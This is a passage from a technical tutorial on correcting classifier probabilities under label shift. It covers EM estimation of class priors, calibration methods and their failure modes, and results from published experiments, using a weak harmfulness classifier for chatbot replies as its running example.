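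With more than two classes, correction can also change how examples rank by their probability of belonging to a given class. Suppose the model gives one example probabilities of 0.45, 0.55 and 0, and another 0.40, 0 and 0.60, where the first class is the most common. The first example is more likely than the second to belong to that class before correction (0.45 against 0.40) but less likely afterwards (0.81 against 0.91), because correction reduces the weight of the second class less than that of the third. A threshold on the raw probability of one class can't reproduce this change in order.

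### Estimating the prior by EM

When the pool's prior is unknown, the algorithm of Saerens and colleagues alternates between correcting the scores and re-estimating the prior:

1. Start with the training prior as the estimate.
2. Correct every score in the pool, using the current estimate.
3. Take the average of the corrected scores as the new estimate.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the estimate stops changing.

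Calibrated scores average to the class prior. If the estimated prior is right, the corrected scores are calibrated on the pool, so their average equals the estimate and EM leaves it unchanged. If the estimate is too high, the corrected scores average less than the estimate, and that average becomes the next estimate, which is closer to the true prior.

In the two-score pool, 26% of replies score 0.8 and the rest score 0.2:

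| Update | Current estimate | 0.8 becomes | 0.2 becomes | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.200 | 0.356 |
| 2 | 0.356 | 0.689 | 0.121 | 0.269 |
| 3 | 0.269 | 0.595 | 0.084 | 0.217 |
| 4 | 0.217 | 0.526 | 0.065 | 0.185 |
| 5 | 0.185 | 0.475 | 0.054 | 0.163 |
| 10 | 0.124 | 0.361 | 0.034 | 0.119 |
| Limit | 0.100 | 0.308 | 0.027 | 0.100 |

In the two-score run, the estimate is 16% after five updates and 10.3% after 20. It converges slowly because the weak model separates the classes poorly, and each late update removes only about a sixth of the remaining error. Five updates were always enough in the 2002 experiments, where the classifiers were better. There is no reason to stop early, since an update needs only the stored scores and takes little time even on a large pool.

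### The likelihood that EM maximises

Expectation-maximization is a general method for fitting a model when some variables are unobserved, in this case the true labels. Chow explains the link through mixtures. If we knew how harmful and harmless replies are distributed, we could look for the mix of the two that best reproduces the pool. The likelihood of a pool of $N$ replies is

$$L(\pi) = \prod_{i=1}^{N}\bigl[\pi\,p(x_i \mid \text{harmful}) + (1-\pi)\,p(x_i \mid \text{harmless})\bigr].$$

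Nobody has these densities for chatbot replies, but Bayes' rule gives each of them from the weak model's score, up to a factor that does not depend on $\pi$. The logarithm becomes

$$\log L(\pi) = \text{constant} + \sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\left(\pi\,\frac{s_i}{\pi_0} + (1-\pi)\,\frac{1-s_i}{1-\pi_0}\right).$$

For the two-score pool, the average per reply is

$$0.26\,\log(0.4 + 1.2\pi) + 0.74\,\log(1.6 - 1.2\pi),$$

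leaving out the constant. Its derivative is zero at $\pi = 0.1$. That is also the answer from inverting the confusion matrix, because with only two scores the pool contains no information beyond the share that scores 0.8.

Continuous scores give EM more information. On the Beta(1,9) pool of 100,000 replies, its estimate has a standard error of about 0.3 percentage points if the weak model is calibrated on its training distribution. For inversion with exactly known error rates, the standard error is 0.4 points at a corrected-scale threshold of 0.226 and 1.4 points at 0.5. *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* also attributes inversion's larger errors to the information that a confusion matrix discards. In its experiments, the likelihood method's mean squared error was between a tenth and a half of inversion's, depending on the size of the shift.

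EM cannot get stuck at a lower local maximum here, a risk that Saerens and colleagues raised but never observed. Each term in the sum is the logarithm of a linear function of $\pi$ and therefore concave, so the sum is concave too, and any local maximum is the global maximum. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* proves this for any number of classes and shows that EM converges to the maximum. The starting estimate has to give every class a positive share, because a class that starts at zero stays there.

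Sulc and Matas worried that EM might miss the optimum because an update does not always bring two different starting estimates closer together, so they also maximised the likelihood by gradient ascent. In 12 tests on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 classes, the two methods led to the same accuracies to two decimal places, and EM converged faster.

The likelihood is concave but can still have a flat top, where many priors fit equally well. If the weak model gives every reply a score of 0.5, the likelihood is the same for every prior, and EM returns the 50% it started with. With two classes, the maximum is unique if even one score differs from the training prior. With more classes, *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation* proves that the true proportions are the only maximum in a large pool if the model is calibrated and no class's score distribution is a combination of the others'. For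 a calibrated model, the second condition is equivalent to the soft confusion matrix having an inverse, so EM needs as much separation between the classes as inverting that matrix does. If a model cannot tell two classes apart, EM can estimate their combined share but not how it divides between them.

The likelihood also provides a test of whether the class proportions have changed. If they have not and the pool is large, twice the gain in log-likelihood from the training prior to the EM estimate follows a chi-squared distribution with one degree of freedom fewer than the number of classes. If 13 of 50 replies score 0.8, the statistic is 12, well above the 6.6 needed for significance at the 1% level. Saerens and colleagues recommend correcting the scores only when the test is significant. This is a weak safeguard on large pools, where tiny errors in the weak model also produce significant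 results. If 51% of 100,000 balanced replies scored 0.8 instead of the expected 50%, the statistic would be 40.

### Hardening the corrected scores

At the true prior, the corrected scores in the two-score pool are 0.308 and 0.027. Both are correct probabilities, but a threshold of 0.5 labels all 100,000 replies harmless. In the EM run, the fourth update lowers the higher corrected score from 0.526 to 0.475, which reduces the share of the pool labeled positive from 26% to zero.

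The all-harmless labels are right for 90% of the pool, compared with 80% for the raw labels. But a student trained on the all-harmless labels would have no positive examples, although EM estimated that the pool contains 10,000. Lowering the threshold does not give 10,000 positives either, because all 26,000 replies with the higher score become positive together. One could label a random 10,000 of these 26,000 positive, of which about 3,080 would be harmful, or keep the corrected scores as soft labels.

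In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities May Significantly Improve...* (2001), Latinne, Saerens and Decaestecker tested the correction on satellite data. They trained a logistic regression on 200 pixels from each of 11 types of land cover, then classified the remaining 1.44 million pixels of the image. EM converged in five updates and estimated the proportions well, putting the most common type at 28.9% against a true 29.7%. Correction reduced the overall error rate from 33.6% to 27.8%, close to the 27.5% achieved with the true proportions.

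The gain came mostly from common types of land, and several rare ones did much worse:

| Type of land | Share of image | Error before correction | Error after EM | Error with true proportions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discontinuous urban fabric | 23.1% | 49.2% | 27.5% | 25.3% |
| Cultivated arable land | 29.7% | 33.1% | 26.8% | 26.6% |
| Continuous urban fabric | 0.2% | 19.1% | 37.7% | 41.8% |
| Rail networks | 0.2% | 25.2% | 49.3% | 57.4% |
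| Road networks | 0.7% | 32.2% | 75.9% | 85.0% |

Correcting with the EM estimate reduced recall on road pixels from 68% to 24%. Using the true proportions would have reduced it further, to 15%. The drop was smaller with EM only because it overestimated the share of roads, at 1.4%.

### The 2002 experiments

Saerens and colleagues tested EM mainly on Ringnorm, an artificial dataset with two overlapping classes. They trained a small neural network on 500 examples of each class and applied it to test sets of 1,000 with between 10% and 90% positives, repeating everything ten times. They also used three medical datasets, training 100 networks for each on 50 examples per class and testing them at a prior of 20%. These are their averages:

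| Data and true prior | EM estimate | Inversion estimate | Accuracy before correction | After EM | With true prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ringnorm, 10% | 14.7% | 18.1% | 90.1% | 93.6% | 94.0% |
| Ringnorm, 20% | 21.4% | 24.2% | 90.3% | 91.9% | 92.2% |
| Ringnorm, 50% | 49.2% | 49.0% | 87.0% | 86.9% | 87.0% |
| Ringnorm, 90% | 85.6% | 80.9% | 88.5% | 91.6% | 92.0% |
| Diabetes, 20% | 24.8% | 31.3% | 67.4% | 76.3% | 78.3% |
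| Breast cancer, 20% | 18.0% | 26.2% | 91.3% | 92.0% | 92.6% |
| Liver disorders, 20% | 24.6% | 21.5% | 68.0% | 75.7% | 79.1% |

EM estimated the prior better than inversion did in most cases, and correcting with EM's estimate gave accuracy close to that from correcting with the true prior. On Ringnorm, the likelihood test was significant in all ten repetitions at every shifted prior and in none at 50%.

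The comparison with inversion was not quite fair, because Saerens and colleagues measured the network's error rates on its own training examples. A network makes more errors on new data, and some of the extra false positives raise inversion's estimate of the positive class's share. Even so, accuracy after correction was nearly the same with inversion as with EM, except on the diabetes data, where EM was about two points better.

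On the diabetes and liver data, the corrected networks are less accurate than a rule that calls every patient negative, even when the correction uses the true prior. With 20% positives, that rule is right 80% of the time. Correct probabilities thresholded at one half could not do worse, so the networks' probabilities must have been wrong in ways that changing the prior does not fix.

Further tests on Ringnorm, with a true prior of 20%, used fewer examples. Shrinking the training set from 1,000 to 100 examples roughly doubled the network's average error in its probabilities, from about 0.11 to 0.20, and raised the EM estimate from 22.0% to 24.9% on the largest test sets. Across all 16 combinations of sizes, EM overestimated the prior by 3.3 points on average and inversion by 6.6. Shrinking the test set from 1,000 to 100 examples made little difference to these averages. But the averages come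 from ten repetitions, and a single estimate from 100 examples can be much further off.

### Keeping the estimate away from zero

On small pools, EM can estimate the prior of a rare class as zero. In the two-score example, 20% of harmless replies score 0.8, so if ten or fewer replies in a random pool of 50 have that score, the likelihood is highest at a prior of zero. This happens about a fifth of the time when the true prior is 10%. When it does, all corrected scores approach zero, including those that were originally high.

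Sulc and Matas prevent this by multiplying the likelihood by a Dirichlet prior, a probability distribution over class proportions, which makes the result a maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. Their version treats all classes alike and has one parameter, $\alpha$. Values above 1 favour proportions away from zero, and a value of 1 gives ordinary EM. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, derive the matching EM update. If $N_k$ is the sum of the corrected probabilities of class $k$ over the $N$ pool examples and there are $K$ classes, the new estimate is

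$$\pi_k = \frac{N_k + \alpha - 1}{N + K(\alpha-1)}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 3$ is like adding two labelled examples of each class to the pool. In a pool of 50 with ten scores of 0.8, the estimate rises from zero to 14%. With 13 such scores, it rises from 10%, which happens to be correct, to 19%. Four imaginary labels can shift the estimate this much because 50 unlabelled replies with noisy scores contain little information about the prior. In the full pool of 100,000, they shift it by only about 0.01 percentage points. The variant matters mainly for small pools, or for many classes with few examples each.

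Sulc and Matas tested it on image classifiers. On CIFAR-100, a MAP estimate with $\alpha = 10$ usually gave higher accuracy than EM, by less than half a point. On the fungi images, MAP raised accuracy by 1.8 points, while EM lowered it. On PlantCLEF, a challenge with 10,000 plant species, EM raised accuracy by 3.4 points and MAP by 2.8. Many of the species did not occur in the test set, so estimates near zero were right for them.

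On the web images, correcting with any of the estimated proportions reduced accuracy, though MAP reduced it least. To check whether EM had overfitted, Sulc and Matas estimated the proportions on half of the test images. The likelihood rose and accuracy fell on both halves. More unlabelled images would not have helped, because the problem was in the model itself. They suspect the cause was its training data, in which only about 66% of the images may have been labelled correctly.

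There is no agreed way to choose $\alpha$. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Prior-Shift Adaptation* (2021) uses $\alpha = 3$ for all its MAP methods, and *Bayesian-based Online Label Shift Estimation with Dynamic Dirichlet Priors* (2025) estimates the parameters of the Dirichlet distribution together with the class proportions.

Gold labels can replace the imaginary ones. Adding 20 harmful and 180 harmless gold replies to the counts in each update gives the maximum-likelihood estimate from the gold set and the pool combined. But on the two-score pool, the gold labels would carry only about 1% of the weight, because the formula assumes that the weak model's 100,000 scores are exactly as reliable as their values imply. If the scores are wrong, gold labels added this way can barely correct the estimate. It is safer to keep the gold count separate and compare it with the EM estimate.

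Sun and colleagues needed the Dirichlet prior because they applied EM to combinations of labels. Suppose harmful replies are more common in one language than in another, and the pool has a different mix of languages from the training data. Harmful replies as a group then look different in the pool, which violates the label shift assumption, but harmful replies within each language may look the same. A model that predicts harm and language together has four classes, and EM can estimate the share of each, but the training data must be labeled for both harm and language.

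The method averaged 95.2% accuracy on bird photographs where the usual pairing of species and background had changed, compared with 93.2% for an uncorrected model. It did worse than the uncorrected model on online comments labelled as toxic or not, averaging 85.0% against 88.0%. Sun and colleagues also trained the corrected models differently, so these differences are not due to EM alone.

### Updating the prior one example at a time

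*Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026) replaces EM's repeated averaging with a running count of hard labels. The method first accepts the model's labels for its most confident predictions. The share it accepts equals the lowest per-class recall on held-out data. The class proportions among these labels are the starting estimate of the prior. The method then takes the remaining examples from most to least confident, corrects each one's probabilities with the current estimate, gives it the most probable label and adds that label to the count. Finally, it corrects and relabels the whole pool using the resulting proportions, and the share of each class among the new labels is the final estimate.

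They compared it with EM and with regularised inversion on CIFAR-10 and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, drawing 50 random sets of class proportions for each degree of shift. The errors below are for CIFAR-10 with 2,500 held-out images. They are mean squared errors, times 1,000, in the ratio of new to old class proportions:

| Scores | Degree of shift | Regularised inversion | EM | Incremental update |
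|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated | Strong | 5.27 | 14.06 | 12.62 |
| Uncalibrated | Mild | 1.62 | 1.45 | 1.08 |
| Calibrated, with a correction for each class | Strong | 4.66 | 3.16 | 2.07 |
| Calibrated, with a correction for each class | Mild | 1.38 | 1.15 | 0.33 |

With well-calibrated scores, the incremental update was the most accurate of the three. Without calibration, inversion was by far the most accurate under strong shift. The paper's claim that the new method consistently beats EM is slightly overstated, since EM was better on MNIST with temperature scaling, which applies the same correction to every class.

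The old proportions used in the ratio mattered as much as the choice between the two methods. *Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* recommends taking them from the model's average prediction on held-out data rather than from a count of the labels. If a model's scores average 55% on balanced data, EM with an old prior of 50% would find a shift in that same data, while an old prior of 55% would leave the estimate unchanged. Zhang and colleagues found that the label count worked better for uncalibrated scores. With 1,000 held-out CIFAR-10 images and a moderate shift, dividing by it cut EM's error from 5.19 to 2.61.

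The incremental method assumes an accurate classifier whose most confident labels are nearly all correct, and a weak model may not meet that assumption. In the two-score example, the lowest recall is 80%, so the method accepts the labels of 80% of the pool. Every reply gives one class or the other a probability of 0.8, so all are equally confident, and 26% of the accepted labels are positive. Correcting with a prior of 26% turns a score of 0.8 into 0.58, which is still above one half, so no label changes. The final estimate is 26%, the same as the uncorrected count, whereas EM finds the true 10%.

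More confident scores would not fix the underlying problem, which is that the method uses the share of replies given a hard positive label as its estimate of the share that are harmful. Even with the correct prior for the Beta(1,9) pool, its last pass would label 0.2% of the replies positive and so estimate that 0.2% are harmful.

Zhang and colleagues also used the estimates to correct the classifiers' predictions. Under strong shift, accuracy rose slightly, but recall averaged over the classes fell significantly. The corrected predictions had fewer false positives for the rare classes but missed more of their true members. Under milder shifts, correction did not significantly change accuracy.

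## When prior correction goes wrong

The correction formula and EM both assume that the weak model's scores are calibrated on data like its training set, and that the examples within each class look the same in the pool as in that training set. Either assumption can fail without any visible sign in the output.

### Overconfident and underconfident scores

Suppose the two-score model sorts replies as before but outputs 0.95 and 0.05 instead of the correct 0.8 and 0.2. The model still gives 26% of the pool the high score, but EM converges to a positive-class prior of 23.3% instead of 10%. If the model outputs 0.7 and 0.3, EM converges to a prior of zero.

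The reason is visible in the formula for EM's answer. For a model trained on balanced data that reports $r$ and $1-r$, the likelihood is highest at

$$\hat\pi = \frac{h - (1-r)}{r - (1-r)},$$

or at zero if this is negative. This is the inversion formula with $r$ in place of the TPR and $1-r$ in place of the FPR. Inversion uses error rates measured on labelled examples, while EM takes them from the scores. A score of 0.95 implies that only 5% of harmless replies score high, so EM attributes most of the 26% to harmful ones. A score of 0.7 implies a false positive rate of 30%, which is more than enough to explain all the high scores with no harmful replies at all.

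| Reported scores | EM estimate of the prior |
|---|---|
| 0.99 and 0.01 | 25.5% |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 23.3% |
| 0.85 and 0.15 | 15.7% |
| 0.80 and 0.20 (correct) | 10.0% |
| 0.75 and 0.25 | 2.0% |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0% |

Inverting a confusion matrix measured on gold labels still gives estimates centred on 10% in every row, because the hard labels are the same. Its weakness is sampling error, which was 4.7 percentage points with 200 random gold labels.

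Stopping EM early is no protection. With scores of 0.7 and 0.3, the estimate drops below 10% at the ninth update and continues to fall.

If $t$ is the correct high score, the error in the estimate is

$$\hat\pi - \pi = \frac{(1-2\pi)(r-t)}{2r-1},$$

as long as the estimate stays between 0 and 1. In *A Unified View of Label Shift Estimation*, Garg and colleagues derive an equivalent expression for two overlapping normal distributions. The error grows with the miscalibration, $r-t$, and with the size of the shift, $1-2\pi$. When the classes are balanced, the second factor is zero. Someone who tries EM on balanced held-out data will therefore get the correct 50% however overconfident the scores are, and will find the fault only on the pool, if at all.

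A larger pool does not correct miscalibration either. Garg and colleagues bound EM's error by the sum of a sampling term and a miscalibration term, and only the sampling term shrinks as the pool grows.

Prior correction does not fix overconfident scores, even when the prior is right. With the true prior of 10%, the correction formula lowers a score of 0.95 to 0.68, but only 31% of the replies with that score are harmful. A threshold of 0.5 would then label 26,000 replies positive, of which 8,000 are harmful.

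### Why temperature scaling leaves a bias

Temperature scaling, the most common remedy for overconfidence, divides a model's log-odds by a single number, the temperature. The best temperature gives the lowest log loss on held-out labelled data. For the scores 0.95 and 0.05, the best temperature is about 2.1, which restores 0.8 and 0.2 exactly.

But a temperature can only make scores more or less extreme, so it cannot move them all towards one class. Take a version of the two-score model that outputs 0.9 and 0.4 when the correct probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2. On balanced data, its mean score is 65%. The best temperature, 1.3, changes the scores to 0.84 and 0.42, and their mean is still 63%.

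Bias-corrected temperature scaling adds a constant $b_k$ for each class. If $z_k$ is the model's raw output for class $k$ and $T$ the temperature, the calibrated probability is

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k/T + b_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T + b_j}}.$$

The constants remove the bias because, at the best fit, the mean predicted probability of each class equals that class's share of the held-out examples. The derivative of the average log loss with respect to $b_k$ is the first of these quantities minus the second for class $k$, and it is zero at the best fit. With two classes, the method is the same as Platt scaling, an older technique that fits a logistic curve to the scores. In the example, the method restores 0.8 and 0.2.

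The bias matters a great deal to EM, and so does the choice of the old prior. These are EM's estimates for the pool with 10% harmful replies:

| Scores given to EM | Old prior from the labels (50%) | Old prior from the mean score |
|---|---|---|
| Uncalibrated: 0.90 and 0.40 | 69% | 21% |
| Temperature scaling: 0.84 and 0.42 | 81% | 9.8% |
| Bias-corrected: 0.80 and 0.20 | 10% | 10% |

Temperature scaling makes the estimate worse when the old prior comes from the labels. A score of 0.42 is only weak evidence against harm when the old prior is 50%, so EM estimates that most low-scoring replies are harmful too. Taking the old prior from the mean score cancels most of the bias, though the near-perfect estimate of 9.8% is partly luck.

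*Maximum Likelihood with Bias-Corrected Calibration is Hard-To-Beat at Label Shift Adaptation* reports a similar collapse on real data, with a model that grades eye disease from retinal photographs. Healthy eyes made up 73% of the original data and either 50% or 90% of the shifted data. When the model was calibrated with temperature scaling and the old prior was estimated from the labels, EM's correction lowered accuracy by about 65 points at 50% healthy and 92 points at 90%. When the old prior was estimated from the model's mean predictions instead, the correction raised accuracy by 2 to 3 points. With bias-corrected temperature scaling, it raised accuracy by 4 to 5 points with either prior.

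### Numbers against the confusion-matrix methods

Alexandari and colleagues also compared how well EM and inversion estimate the new class proportions. They trained ten networks on each of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, held back 10,000 training images for calibration and confusion matrices, and drew random class proportions for the test set. The table gives the median squared error in the ratio of new to old class proportions, multiplied by 1,000. For all the EM results, the old prior comes from mean predictions. Both kinds of inversion use bias-corrected probabilities.

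| Data and shift | EM, uncalibrated | EM, temperature scaling | EM, bias-corrected | Inversion | Regularised inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, strong | 7.95 | 6.93 | 0.22 | 1.04 | 0.93 |
| CIFAR-10, mild | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| CIFAR-100, strong | 1,716 | 305 | 116 | 304 | 236 |
| CIFAR-100, mild | 363 | 139 | 88 | 97 | 73 |
| Eye disease, 73% to 90% healthy | 57 | 53 | 10 | 14 | 22 |
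| Eye disease, 73% to 50% healthy | 197 | 209 | 195 | 464 | 423 |

Bias correction cut EM's error on CIFAR-10 under strong shift by a factor of about 30, moving EM from the worst method to the best. Under mild shift, the choice of method mattered much less, and regularised inversion did best on CIFAR-100. Inversion gains little from calibration. On CIFAR-10 under strong shift, its error was 0.92 with uncalibrated probabilities.

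Expected calibration error, the usual measure of calibration, would not have predicted these results. It groups predictions by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. On CIFAR-10 it was 1.0% after temperature scaling and 0.9% after bias correction, although EM's errors differed thirtyfold between the two. The measure uses only each example's most probable class, so it can miss a bias spread over the other classes. Log loss on held-out data separated the two methods better, and Alexandari and colleagues found that it tracked the benefit to EM more closely.

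Garg and colleagues explain that when EM beats inversion, the advantage comes from finer calibration and not from maximising a likelihood. A confusion matrix can be used to build a calibrated model by giving every example the class frequencies observed among held-out examples with the same predicted class. In the two-score case, this replaces 0.95 and 0.05 with 0.8 and 0.2, and EM then estimates 10%. When they ran EM on such scores for MNIST and CIFAR-10, it performed about as well as inversion, while EM on bias-corrected scores beat both.

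Finer calibration also needs more labelled data. In a simulation with known probabilities, dividing the scores into more bins always reduced the error, but Garg and colleagues warn that more bins could lead to overfitting when the amount of labelled data is fixed.

### A less favourable test on news stories

Esuli, Molinari and Sebastiani (2020), in *A Critical Reassessment of the Saerens-Latinne-Decaestecker Algorithm for Posterior Probability Adjustment*, reached a much more cautious conclusion about EM. They tested four standard types of classifier on 517,978 Reuters news stories covering 37 topics. For each trial they drew 1,000 training stories and 1,000 test stories, choosing the class proportions of each set separately at random. They ran 18,500 trials per classifier on two-class tasks and 500 for each number of classes above two.

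The baseline was a plain count of hard labels. The table below shows the error in the class proportions, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over the classifiers. The last column shows how EM changed the calibrated classifiers' Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the true labels.

| Classes | Uncalibrated: count | Uncalibrated: EM | Calibrated: count | Calibrated: EM | Brier score after EM |
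|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.046 | 0.079 | 0.009 | 0.005 | 28% better |
| 5 | 0.014 | 0.023 | 0.008 | 0.009 | 6% better |
| 10 | 0.016 | 0.044 | 0.015 | 0.022 | 28% worse |
| 20 | 0.021 | 0.091 | 0.021 | 0.049 | 57% worse |
| 37 | 0.021 | 0.137 | 0.022 | 0.077 | 72% worse |

Esuli and colleagues recommend EM only when the classifier is calibrated, there are about five classes or fewer, and the shift is large enough. The chatbot pool has two classes and a large shift, so the remaining concern is whether the classifier is calibrated.

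Their results with many classes seem to contradict the good results on CIFAR-100. The most likely explanation is calibration. With 37 classes, 1,000 training stories average 27 per class, and the same stories had to be used for both training and calibration. On CIFAR-100, the calibrator had 70 to 100 held-out images per class. The news experiments also used Platt scaling, which calibrates each class's score separately. Garg and colleagues show that this does not guarantee that EM finds the true proportions, because the probabilities for all classes have to be right together.

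### Which data the calibrator needs

The calibrator needs labelled examples with the same class proportions as the weak model's training data. As with the confusion matrix, the weak model must not have trained on these examples, or the scores will stay overconfident.

Holding back part of the labelled data is the simplest solution. Esuli and colleagues instead used ten-fold cross-validation on the training stories. This leaves all the labelled data available for training the final model, but it requires ten extra training runs, which may take too much compute for a finetuned language model.

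Prior correction goes wrong if the scores have already been calibrated on a gold set from the pool. A calibrator with a bias term, fitted on those labels, turns the two-score model's 0.8 into 0.308, which is already the right probability for the pool. Applying the prior correction would divide the odds by nine a second time, and the average corrected score would fall to 1.5%. Running EM on the pool-calibrated scores with an old prior of 50% would produce an estimate of no harmful replies. Anyone with enough gold labels to calibrate on the pool should do so and skip the correction.

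### When the examples within a class change

Suppose a quarter of the harmless replies in the weak model's training data concern sensitive topics such as medicine or drugs. The model gives a high score to half of these and to a tenth of the other harmless replies, so its false positive rate is 20%. In the pool, half of the harmless replies concern sensitive topics. The false positive rate there is 30%, even though the rate for each kind of reply is unchanged.

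High scores now make up 35% of the pool. Inversion with the old error rates estimates that 25% of replies are harmful, and EM gives the same estimate because both methods assume label shift, which has failed here. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that label shift holds. The corrected high score is 0.57, so a threshold of 0.5 labels 35,000 replies positive, of which only 8,000 are harmful.

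When harmful replies are rare, changes among them shift the estimated prior less than changes among harmless replies do. If harmful replies became subtler and the true positive rate fell from 80% to 60%, the estimated prior would fall from 10% to 6.7%. At a prior of 10%, a change in the false positive rate moves the estimate nine times as far as an equal change in the true positive rate.

### Group imbalance within classes

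A change in the mix of examples within classes can also reduce what a student gains over its weak supervisor. Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) studied this in *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, using groups that cut across the classes. In their example of classifying cows and camels, most photographs show cows in pastures and camels in deserts, and photographs with an unusual background for the animal form the minority group. That group's share can change while the proportions of cows and camels stay the same, so correcting the class prior would not address the problem.

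Write $\eta_\ell$ for the minority group's fraction in the weak model's training data, $\eta_u$ for its fraction in the pool and $\eta_t$ for its fraction in the test data. The theory covers linear regression on features from pretrained models. In the simplest case, the student picks up on group differences in a way unrelated to the weak model's, and the pool is very large. The expected squared errors are then proportional to

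$$\text{weak model: } 1 + d + S(\eta_t-\eta_\ell)^2, \qquad \text{student: } 1 + S(\eta_u-\eta_\ell)^2.$$

Here $d$ is the number of group-related features that the weak model uses, and $S$ measures how far apart the two groups are in those features. If the pool has the same group mix as the weak model's training data, the student's second term is zero and the student always does better. Otherwise, the student's gain shrinks as the squared difference between the two fractions grows.

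The student can even do worse than the weak model. With a minority fraction of 40% in the training data, 10% in the pool and 50% in the test data, this happens whenever $S$ exceeds $12.5d$, regardless of the pool's size. The rule can fail if the two models represent the groups in similar ways, because the best minority fraction for the pool can then be some distance from the fraction in the training data.

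Liu and colleagues then trained classifiers on four image datasets, using pairs drawn from five pretrained vision models. When the weak model's training data had balanced groups, the student gained more as the minority fraction of the pool increased. When the training data had few or no minority examples, the student gained on a pool with the same imbalance, but its gain fell as the pool became more balanced.

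They also propose a remedy that needs no group labels. After the usual training, the student trains again on the examples it is most confident about, with a loss that penalises confident disagreement with the weak label less heavily. This improved average accuracy in 67 of 70 comparisons, with mean relative improvements of 4% to 12% across the datasets. When the weak model came from unbalanced data and the pool was balanced, selecting confident examples tended to remove minority examples, which brought the pool's group mix closer to that of the weak model's training data.

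None of these experiments varied the class proportions, so they do not establish that a student's gain shrinks with the squared difference between class priors.

### Checks that gold labels allow

Label shift leaves the true and false positive rates unchanged, so you can test for it by measuring both rates on a gold set of replies from the pool and comparing them with the held-out rates.

A second test checks whether the corrected scores are calibrated on the gold replies. The two tests together distinguish miscalibration from a failure of label shift, as the expected results for 200 gold replies show:

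| | No fault | Overconfident scores (0.95 and 0.05) | More sensitive topics in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate (20% on held-out data) | 20% | 20% | 30% |
| High-scoring gold replies | 52 | 52 | 70 |
| Share of these that are harmful | 31% | 31% | 23% |
| Corrected score after EM | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.57 |
| EM estimate of the prior | 10% | 23% | 25% |

If the corrected scores are wrong but the error rates on the held-out data and the pool match, recalibrating on the held-out data should fix them. If the error rates differ, the held-out data no longer represent the pool, and it is better to estimate the prior and tune the threshold directly on the gold labels.

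With 180 harmless gold replies, a test at the 5% level would detect the rise in the false positive rate from 20% to 30% about nine times in ten. With only 20 harmful ones, it would detect a fall in the true positive rate from 80% to 60% somewhat more than half the time. Fortunately, the false positive rate matters more when positives are rare.

Error rates at a single threshold can stay constant while the rest of the score distribution changes. Comparing the full score distributions of harmless gold replies and harmless held-out replies would catch some of these cases. Measuring error rates separately by topic or length would catch others, but each subgroup would have fewer labels.

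### Language models that answer a prompt

A weak model may also be a general language model prompted with a question such as "Is this reply harmful?" to give probabilities for "yes" and "no". It has no training set for the task, so there are no class frequencies to use as the old prior and no held-out data with the same class proportions. It can still lean towards one answer, and the lean depends on the prompt's wording, the label words and any examples included.

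*Calibrate Before Use* (Zhao, Wallace and colleagues, 2021) proposed contextual calibration to measure this lean. The method runs the model on a meaningless input such as "N/A" in place of the text, divides each answer's probability for the real text by its probability for the meaningless input, and rescales the results to sum to 1. If the model gives "yes" a probability of 70% for "N/A" and 80% for a real text, the corrected probability is 63%. The method raised the average accuracy of GPT-2 and GPT-3 by up to 30 percentage points and made it less dependent on the choice of prompt.

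Contextual calibration assumes that a model should give every answer the same probability when the input is meaningless. That is reasonable for "Is this review positive or negative?" but not for the chatbot pool, because "N/A" is a harmless reply. If the model gives "N/A" a 5% chance of being harmful, the correction would raise a genuine reply's probability of being harmful from 20% to 83%.

Prior matching, from *Mitigating Word Bias in Zero-shot Prompt-based Classifiers* (Liusie, Manakul and Gales, 2023), multiplies each class's probability by a weight, rescales, and adjusts the weights until the average probabilities over the unlabelled texts match a chosen prior. Unlike EM, which estimates the new prior from a known old one, it needs the new prior but not the old. Liusie and colleagues matched to equal class proportions and report large, consistent gains, with results that closely followed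 those of the best thresholds chosen in hindsight.

If a pool has 10% positives, equal proportions would be the wrong target. Prior matching would raise the two-score model's 0.8 and 0.2 to 0.90 and 0.36, and the soft labels would average 50%. With a target of 10%, which can be estimated from a count of gold labels, prior matching gives the correct values of 0.308 and 0.027.

Matching to a gold count also handles overconfidence fairly well. With the same prior, it turns scores of 0.95 and 0.05 into 0.38 and 0.002, while the correction formula gives 0.68 and 0.006. The method is not specific to prompted models, so it is a sensible fallback for any weak model whose calibration is in doubt.

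With two classes, both methods preserve the order of the scores, so for hard labels they only move the threshold. The 2026 studies of language-model annotators described earlier mostly chose thresholds on labelled examples instead. The best thresholds varied widely, even within a single task, which suggests that a model's bias toward one class is hard to predict.

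## What the student inherits from hardened labels, and how training can correct it

A student trained on hard labels also learns from the mistakes in them. If those mistakes are random within each class, the student can still learn to rank examples correctly, and adjusting its decision threshold corrects the remaining error. Thresholding a weak model's probabilities doesn't produce random mistakes, so adjusting the student's threshold corrects only part of the error.

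### Labels flipped at random

The earlier formula for what a student can learn assumes that labelling errors strike at random within each class. Write $r_+$ for the share of harmful replies that get a negative label, $r_-$ for the share of harmless ones that get a positive label, and $\eta(x)$ for the true probability that reply $x$ is harmful. The probability of a positive label is then

$$\tilde\eta(x) = (1-r_+-r_-)\,\eta(x) + r_-.$$

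The student's outputs now run from $r_-$ to $1-r_+$ instead of from 0 to 1. A reply is more likely harmful than not when $\eta(x)$ exceeds one half, and at that point the student's output is

$$\frac{1-r_++r_-}{2},$$

the middle of the new range. Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues (2013), in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, derived this threshold. On the Beta(1,9) pool, it depends heavily on where the weak model's scores were cut:

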